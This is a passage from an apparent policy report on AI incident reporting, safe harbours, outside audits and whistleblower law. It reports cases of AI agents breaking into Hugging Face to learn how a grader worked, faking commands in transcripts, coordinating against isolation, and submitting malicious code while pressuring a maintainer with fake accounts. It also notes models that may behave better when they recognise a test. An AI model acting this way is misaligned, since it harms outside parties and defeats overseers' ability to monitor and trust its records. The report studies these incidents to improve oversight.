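The safe harbour makes a large difference in California, but only because it blocks lawsuits. A promise not to impose the state's $1 million penalty for failing to report would offer companies almost nothing, since a company that reports on time does not owe that penalty. A useful safe harbour would have to cover claims under other laws, such as the public nuisance and unfair competition claims that California's attorney general has brought against OpenAI. Legislators may not want to give up such claims.

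A state also cannot make customers trust a company again or protect it from the federal government, which placed controls on Anthropic after the company had cooperated with it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommended safe harbours for outsiders who test a model, whereas GovAI proposes to protect the developer that reports an incident. Protecting outside evaluators makes them more likely to discover problems, so it could encourage companies to report without excusing them from anything.

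### Why a duty to report can discourage looking

The calculation so far assumes that the company already knows about the incident. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that when companies can choose whether to find out, they will investigate less if they must disclose whatever they discover.

Suppose a developer can run a test that is equally likely to show that its model is safe or unsafe. Customers will pay $100 million for a model they know to be safe, nothing for one they know to be unsafe, and $50 million for one they know nobody has tested. If the law requires the developer to publish the result, testing brings in $100 million half the time and nothing the other half. The average is $50 million, which the developer could earn without testing, so on average it loses whatever the test costs.

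Now suppose disclosure is voluntary. The developer can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Customers know this, so they pay less for any model without a published result. If a third of developers have tested their models, such a model has a 40% chance of being safe and is worth $40 million. Testing now brings in an average of $70 million, compared with $40 million without testing, so the developer will pay up to $30 million for the test.

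In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company gains from testing even when it must disclose the result, because it can adjust its price to what it learns. But it gains less than it would if it could hide bad results, so companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary. The drawback is that they can then keep the worst results from the public, which would learn everything companies know under a mandatory rule. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the harm from hiding some of it.

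Large fines for late reports probably have only a modest effect on routine testing of AI models, since developers have to test a model to improve and sell it, and a safety test can show them what to fix. The fines are more likely to discourage searches of old records. Anthropic's scan of its old transcripts could do little for sales, and each incident it found was another it had to explain. A company facing a large fine for each late report might decide not to run such a search.

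#### What would offset the disincentive

Governments can require companies to investigate risks. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would have no such drawback if the government could perfectly control what companies investigate, but regulators seldom know enough to do this. They note that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how their products resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. A fixed list of AI safety tests would have similar gaps and would go out of date faster. The EU's broader duty to evaluate models with systemic risk and LawAI's proposal that developers maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents both avoid a fixed list, but they leave more to the company's judgement.

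Strict liability would also help. Under this rule a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so it cannot save money by staying ignorant of a danger. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, consumers who know they will receive compensation no longer need the information, so mandatory disclosure makes no difference. Under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it was careless, it still has a reason not to investigate.

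Strict liability has limits for AI. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns, and a near miss produces no damages. The rule would give developers a reason to look for dangers, but not necessarily to tell a regulator what they found.

### What aviation, medicine and cybersecurity suggest

Other industries have tried combinations of duties, penalties and protection. US aviation is the best-known example, and it provides the clearest evidence that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers.

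#### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Several AI developers had a similar problem in 2026, when they ran tests in Irregular's faulty environments.

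The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976. Anyone involved in aviation can report a hazard or a mistake to it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. NASA's staff remove anything that could identify the person who reported and return the part of the form with their name on it as a receipt.

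FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what pilots get in return. The FAA will not use the reports as evidence against anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation from another source, it may still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
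2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
4. The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware or should have become aware of it.

The words "should have become aware" mean that a pilot cannot gain time by failing to notice a mistake. California's AI law has no such wording.

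NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million so far. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA can be this selective because specialists read every report. Near-miss reporting for AI would need similar screening if it brought in the tens of thousands of events that developers are investigating.

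In the worked example's terms, the system leaves pilots with very little to lose by reporting, and *p* is not negligible, because controllers may also see a plane leave its assigned course. A pilot who has made an honest mistake gains protection by filling in a form.

This arrangement would be hard to apply to AI developers. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides the pilot among many thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that a description of an incident could identify the company. Aviation also protects individuals who admit their own mistakes, while the AI laws require reports from companies, whose lawyers and executives will weigh what to include. An engineer who ignored an alert might speak more freely to an outside body than to a manager.

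The two systems also cover different events. The NASA system collects mainly near misses because the FAA's protection excludes accidents, which airlines and pilots must report under other rules. The state AI laws require reports of harm and leave out most near misses.

#### Side effects that doctors do not report

Making it safe to report may not be enough to get people to do it. Doctors usually have little to fear from reporting a suspected side effect, but Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Doctors are busy, and they often cannot tell whether the drug or the illness caused a symptom. An engineer who sees an agent behave oddly may be just as unsure whether it matters, and a safe harbour will not prompt a report from someone who does not recognise that the event is worth reporting.

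Drug regulators can still learn when many cases go unreported, because many patients take the same medicine and a rare reaction that appears in enough reports will stand out. An AI regulator that hears about one escape in twenty may miss a kind that happens only once.

Drug companies face stricter rules than doctors. As Polinsky and Shavell note, companies testing a new drug in the United States must report any finding from laboratory animals that suggests a significant risk to people, even if the drug has not yet hurt anyone. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to report dangerous behaviour they see in testing, but the state laws mostly lack one. Drug companies also need the regulator's permission to sell, so the regulator can withhold approval if the evidence has a suspicious gap. No AI regulator in California, New York or Illinois has that power.

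#### Companies that suffer cyberattacks

Incidents that companies keep quiet about are usually impossible to count. The FBI could count them in the case of the Hive ransomware gang, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, because it had spent months inside the gang's computer systems and could see whom the gang had attacked. The FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of the victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. Most victims had evidently decided that reporting would do them more harm than good.

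Congress combined a duty to report with a safe harbour in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Companies in critical sectors must report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, subject to detailed rules that CISA writes. Regulators generally may not punish a company using information they got only from its report, and nobody can sue a company merely for submitting one. CISA can subpoena a company that does not report and ignores its questions. New York adopted the same 72-hour limit for AI incidents, but without these legal protections.

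The act doesn't fit AI developers well, because the companies it covers are usually victims. A developer whose agent has broken into someone else's systems is reporting damage done by its own product, so it has more reason to fear a lawsuit from the victim and can expect less public sympathy. Hugging Face was the victim of an attack, so it could announce the breach within days without admitting that it had attacked anyone.

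### Can companies buy immunity?

Critics of safe harbours argue that a company could use them to avoid punishment while carrying on as before. Southwest Airlines did something close to this in 2007, under a separate FAA programme that let airlines avoid penalties by disclosing their own violations.

FAA rules required airlines to inspect certain Boeing 737s regularly for cracks in the fuselage. According to the US Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), Southwest discovered on 14 March 2007 that it had broken this rule and told an FAA inspector the next day. The inspector did not order the airline to ground the affected planes, and Southwest flew them on 1,451 more flights over nine days, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. The inspector encouraged the airline to formally disclose the violation so that it would avoid any penalty, and the FAA accepted the disclosure.

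Congress took up the case the following year. In *Critical Lapses in FAA Safety Oversight of Airlines*, Sabatini (2008), the FAA's associate administrator for safety, addressed whether the case reflected badly on the agency's voluntary disclosure programmes in general. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2010), which handles disclosures from federal whistleblowers, announced that investigators had substantiated a second case, in which the FAA had again knowingly let Southwest disclose a violation and keep flying planes in an unsafe condition. The information came from Charalambe Boutris, an FAA safety inspector in the office that supervised the airline.

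An AI developer could use a safe harbour in the same way. It might report that agents were escaping from a test, receive immunity and restart the test. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding a compromised service in July 2026, even without a safe harbour. A developer could also wait until a journalist called and then file a report before the story was published.

Supporters can reply that the FAA broke the programme's own rules. Airlines were supposed to stop a violation as soon as they discovered it, but in both cases the agency let Southwest continue. A safe harbour for AI could protect a company only if it stops the activity, fixes the cause and lets someone outside the company check the fix. It could exclude deliberate violations, repeated failures of the same kind, and reports filed after the regulator or the press knew. The conditions for pilots already exclude deliberate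 acts and recent offenders.

This reply is sound but incomplete. The FAA's programme had good conditions on paper, but an inspector who was close to the airline did not enforce them. An AI regulator would supervise only a handful of companies and depend on them for information, so its staff could easily become reluctant to reject a report. One remedy is for one body to receive the reports and another to decide whether the company has earned protection, much as aviation splits these roles between NASA and the FAA.

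The state can also reduce the penalty for those who report instead of waiving it, as in Kaplow and Shavell's scheme. Suppose outsiders would discover a hidden incident 20% of the time and the penalty for hiding it is $600 million. Hiding then costs the company from the worked example an average of $130 million, while reporting costs it $50 million. The regulator could charge up to $80 million for the incident, and the company would still do better by reporting. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, hiding costs an average of only about $10 million. To persuade the company to report, California would have to spare it most of its $50 million loss, and could not charge it a meaningful amount for the incident. A state that wants reports without granting immunity therefore first needs to raise the penalty for concealment or make discovery much more likely.

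## Can outside auditors and testers find what companies leave out?

Outside auditors can make it more likely that someone discovers an incident a company has missed or hidden. In a third-party audit, an outside body with agreed access examines a company's safety claims. Sometimes preparing for an audit is enough to uncover an incident. In August 2026, Anthropic's staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluation group, when they noticed test runs that their first search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the January break-in was in those runs. Anthropic ran its much larger scan only after this discovery, and found no other incidents as serious.

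### What an auditor can check at each level of access

| What the auditor can use | Claims it can check | Claims it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether the safeguards stop ordinary misuse | What the model could do without them; anything about unreleased models |
| A version with safeguards removed | What the model can do, at a minimum | Whether it behaves the same way outside a test |
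| The model's internals and raw reasoning | Whether it recognised a test or planned to deceive | How the company uses and supervises it |
| Internal documents and logs | What happened in training and internal use; whether staff followed procedure | Events nobody logged; documents the company kept back |
| Interviews with staff | Who knew about a problem and what they decided | Anything staff do not know or are afraid to say |

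A tester who has only the public product cannot tell whether a model failed at a task because it lacks the skill or because a filter blocked it. With the filters off, the tester can measure the skill, but a more expert tester might get better results from the same model.

Testing is a weak way to rule out rare misconduct. If a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misconduct in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean runs, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. A developer whose agents carry out a million tasks could still have up to about 3,000 cases of misconduct. The developer's own logs are better evidence than any test outsiders could realistically run, especially if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

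Raw reasoning is the text a model writes for itself before it acts. It can reveal why the model did something, though the model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences it. Researchers with access to the weights can also look for signs of deception in the model's internal calculations, or retrain the model to see whether it has been hiding an ability. But to find out whether anyone at the company responded to an alert, an auditor needs documents and interviews, and an interview may be the only way to learn that a document is missing.

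METR's access has grown a great deal. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits, because it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Anthropic later supplied internal documents, written answers and staff interviews for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then let METR study their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

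Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, the model's architecture or legally privileged information. Excluding privileged material could keep auditors out of an internal inquiry that lawyers directed.

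### Two reviews of one risk report

METR had the chance to review two chapters of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), with very different levels of access for each. One chapter concerns misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and mainly covers Mythos 5 and a system Anthropic calls "Model 2". Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if some of this turned out to be wrong.

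*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's check.

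The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe in this respect even if nobody understands its aims. This reasoning will no longer hold once models become capable enough, and Anthropic will then need the evidence about aims and safeguards that the reviewers found weak. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk.

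The public version of the report left out examples that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only that version would have formed too favourable a view and had no way of knowing it.

The other chapter covers automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. METR reviewed it with access to the private report and extensive other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's companion study estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they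 had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

The comparison is imperfect because the chapters deal with different risks. But reviewers who had only the report could point out weaknesses in its argument, while those with company data could dispute a specific finding. METR had also criticized Anthropic's previous report, from February. METR (2026) concluded in May that the chapter on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey response. METR then reviewed a revised version. An evaluator without much access can evidently still improve a draft by reading it carefully.

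### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI brought in outsiders soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI released its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

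OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

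The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI searched for agents that had used a shared message board and gave them another 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. To check whether this was enough, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

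About 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Around 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Earlier accounts had described agents hunting for test answers, but the agents had already worked out how to generate those.

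Agents usually began looking for ways to cheat after receiving a task that they could not solve as instructed. A developer might therefore have eliminated their reason for the attack by removing impossible tasks, but not by hiding the answers better. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible in this sense.

The investigators also found that the agents had tampered with the evidence, faking commands in at least 96 transcripts. All the fakes they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out having missed more skilful ones. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short chunks of text that a model processes), so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. One of its summaries described an agent using stolen credentials to submit malicious code, but did not make clear that this was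 deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

Much of what a regulator would want to know was out of scope. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a pattern, how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be enough. The agreed dates excluded the unauthorised messages that OpenAI's staff had noticed in May and the agents' further compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigation could not establish what staff knew before the attack, which is central to California's lawsuit.

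OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. It limited the published report to 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. A commenter on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The criticism is partly fair, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied the data they said was missing. Without its cooperation, nobody outside the company would have learned the agents' motive.

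### When the tester sees the misconduct

The UK AI Security Institute ran its own test in July 2026 and held the records, so it did not have to ask a company what had happened. The institute gave several models a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and misuse filters off. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*.

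In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that the institute found no resulting harm. The institute detected the problem on 28 July, and news outlets were reporting its findings by 7 August. Australia waited far longer to hear about the breach of its Medicare portal.

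Because the institute held the records, it could also replay the scenario. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the testers asked the model separately, it often replied that attacking would be harmful, so an auditor who had only questioned it about its values could easily have passed it.

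Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also mentioned being in a test more often. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test, in which case they might behave worse in ordinary use. The institute cannot settle this by running more tests of the same kind. Records of how Anthropic's staff and customers use the models would be better evidence, but the company holds them.

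The institute made much the same mistake as the companies when it let a model with its safeguards off reach the open internet without watching it closely enough. It has since searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour and is adding real-time monitoring to future tests. A duty to report test incidents should therefore cover outside testers as well as developers.

No UK statute gives the institute a right to access any of these models. It tests them under voluntary agreements, and the memoranda of understanding that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the British government in 2025 are not legally binding. The institute is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe. A developer can decide which models to provide, when, and whether to switch off the safeguards. CAISI, its American counterpart, also depends on companies' consent.

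Developers benefit from the institute's findings, and governments give some weight to its approval of their cooperation. But developers can stop cooperating. If Anthropic stopped, the institute could still buy access to the public Claude models, but it would need an invitation to use Mythos 5. The institute published embarrassing findings about two of its most important partners within days, which suggests that it does not simply protect them. The arrangement has not yet been tested by a company that wants to keep a dangerous result quiet before a major release.

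### What happens when companies choose their auditors

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

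The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. Plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

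Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Auditing firms that worked in both groups in the same year reported more truthfully when the plant was not their client, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their skills.

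The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved less without the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI. A second engineer can take another sample from the same chimney, but checking METR's work on Hugging Face would require the same transcripts and several days at OpenAI.

AI companies now choose their own evaluators. Anthropic selected METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research. Several companies, including Anthropic, pledged in the White House Accord to work with outside evaluators, but under that pledge they can still choose which ones.

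Payment is a smaller problem for METR than it was for Gujarat's auditors. METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses, although it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to analyse the Hugging Face data. METR reports on its blog that it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Anthropic's criteria also exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess. These rules would not help if Anthropic stopped inviting an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

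METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledges that this affects its reporting. Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that not wanting to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Anthropic gave METR much wider access after METR had criticised its February report, which suggests that criticism does not always lead a developer to restrict an evaluator's access.

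Outside reviewers differ in how freely they can publish their findings. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic later agreed that it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. SecureBio, in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, still needs approval to publish, according to NDTV. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Employees may still be reluctant to speak, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that involved communication with METR.

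### Audits required by law

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, and the state will receive a redacted report. Developers will presumably hire and pay the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's plants did. The redactions could also remove the information the state most needs. If Illinois had received only the public version of Anthropic's August report, its officials would not have seen the examples that lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

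An audit could still make companies more willing to report. The earlier worked example used a $1 million penalty, also the maximum for a first violation in Illinois. At that level, a company reports an incident only if the chance of discovery exceeds 98%, or 39% with a safe harbour against lawsuits. Suppose outsiders would discover the incident 20% of the time and an audit would independently catch it 30% of the time. The combined chance is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%, so the company would report with the safe harbour but not without it. The auditor would have to search logs for unreported incidents, because checking only whether the company has the right documents would add almost nothing to the chance of discovery.

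Some legislators have proposed wider rights for auditors. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly audit and given the auditor access to unredacted materials. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors, but developers who can choose among accredited bodies have a reason to pick the most lenient, which is what went wrong in Gujarat.

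Accreditation can include checks on auditors' work, as it does in financial auditing. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 that registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can bar them from the field. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the board's inspections serve as an independent check, as repeat measurements did in Gujarat. A similar board for AI could re-examine a sample of audits each year, with a legal right to see the evidence behind them.

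A government could also adopt the Gujarat design more directly by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. New York will charge developers a levy to fund its AI office.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. The commenter who criticised OpenAI's terms suggested following the example of the US National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators can inspect wreckage and records and issue subpoenas. Airlines cannot choose the questions these investigators ask. Under similar rules, OpenAI could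 not have excluded the events of May from the Hugging Face investigation. The EU can already appoint experts to evaluate a model, but it has no equivalent standing body for AI incidents.

### Trade secrets, security and a shortage of auditors

Companies object that audits expose valuable secrets. This concern is reasonable, because the details that explain a model's behaviour, such as how the company trained it, are often the ones rivals want. But it is a better reason to restrict publication than to restrict access. An auditor can read the details under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the conclusions.

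METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings behind its conclusions about the risks of automated research, so readers have to take more on trust. METR can at least tell readers when a redaction matters. A law could go further by giving a regulator the full report, but Illinois will collect the redacted version.

Security is a more serious concern, since an auditor with deep access is another target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Investigators can reduce the danger by working on the company's premises and using its equipment, as they did at OpenAI. But the company could then watch what they look for, unless they had a private workspace or something like the European Commission's power to have logging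 turned off.

The shortage of qualified auditors is the hardest of these problems to solve quickly. METR has placed six people at Anthropic alone and also works with Google, Meta and OpenAI. Assigning auditors at random does little if only two or three organisations can do the job. Large consultancies have plenty of staff but less experience of testing frontier models. If the law requires audits before there are enough auditors, the result could be cheap audits that favour the company being audited, as happened in Gujarat.

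Supporters of mandatory audits can reply that requiring audits will lead more people to become auditors, and that Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare. Legislators could also begin with narrow tasks that more people can do, such as checking that a company keeps complete logs, searches them and reports what it finds. An auditor can tell whether a company has searched its transcripts without understanding the model's internals.

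## What can employees tell regulators?

Auditors can check the documents a company gives them, but often only an employee can tell a regulator which ones it withheld. Employees can also reveal that a report was false or was never filed, which makes hiding an incident riskier.

Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention this warning on 31 August, when it answered a letter from Texas congressman Greg Casar, and Casar could not have spotted the omission from the answer itself. On 29 October, a group of 20 House Democrats led by Casar wrote to OpenAI about the warning,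 citing The New York Times as their source.

### What California protects

California's general whistleblower law already prohibited employers from punishing employees who report legal violations to a government agency or a superior. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that SB 53 made this protection more useful by placing new legal duties on AI companies, which gave employees more violations to report. The law now protects any employee of a frontier developer who tells the state attorney general that the company failed to report a critical safety incident, misled the public about catastrophic risk or ignored its own safety framework. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company did so, and is protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

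SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken the law. They must be "covered employees", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must be specific and substantial and result from a catastrophic risk, as defined in the rest of the act. A covered employee can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate.

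It is unclear how many people this includes. LawAI points out that information security staff help to prevent the theft of model weights, so a broad reading would cover all of them. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must send the employee monthly updates. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Directors warned this way will find it hard to argue later that they did not know about the concern.

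The internal channel has weaknesses. An employee may use it in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause, which is a stricter test. LawAI also notes that the act does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous employee. This may be easy if only five people have seen the evidence.

An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. This much higher standard helps employees because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A judge can order temporary relief during the case, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. The state's own fine for retaliation is at most $10,000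 per violation, so a large developer has more to fear from the employee's lawsuit.

### Who and what California leaves out

The legislature removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded. This omission is serious because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and evaluate their safety. The protections for reporting dangers also bind only frontier developers, so they would not have stopped a testing company such as Irregular from dismissing an employee who told California about the company's faulty test environments.

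Many concerns are legal to raise but unprotected, so a company can fire an employee for raising them. LawAI observes that a danger to 49 people falls below the act's threshold for catastrophic risk, and that a cyberattack directed by humans does not count, however large. New York's general whistleblower law protects people, including contractors, who report a danger of significant harm to even one person.

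Near misses are likely to be the most common gap. Cal OES has said that the Hugging Face breach fell below its reporting threshold, so an employee who disclosed a similar break-in would struggle to argue that the company had broken the law by not reporting it. The employee would have a stronger case if the company had also made misleading public statements about how safely it tested its models.

Protection also depends on who receives the information. SB 53 does not explicitly protect employees who go to the public, even when danger is imminent, and it does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators. LawAI also doubts that the act's phrase "a federal authority" includes members of Congress.

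### Anonymous reports to the EU and New York

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool at the end of November 2025. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can write in any official EU language. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, a secure inbox lets them answer follow-up questions anonymously. Officials can therefore ask for a missing date or log, which they could not do with an anonymous letter. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's two other complaint channels require people to identify themselves.

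Legal protection followed eight months later. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to prohibit retaliation against people who report certain breaches of EU law they learned about through their work. Unlike SB 53, it can also protect a whistleblower's relatives, which would matter in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI. But according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, the Commission warned that the directive would cover reports of AI Act infringements only from 2 August 2026. Before then, an employee had this protection only if the report also concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

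The directive may do little for engineers in California because it works through the national laws of EU countries. Someone with a Californian employment contract would probably have to rely on California's protections. SB 53 protects employees who report a danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the AI Office is neither. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of violations to "a government or law enforcement agency". A court might have to decide whether that includes a European agency, so reporting anonymously could be an engineer's best protection.

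In September, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe AI before the state's AI law takes effect (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*). Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* explains that her office can already use state data security law and the federal law against hacking to act on these reports.

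### The federal bill

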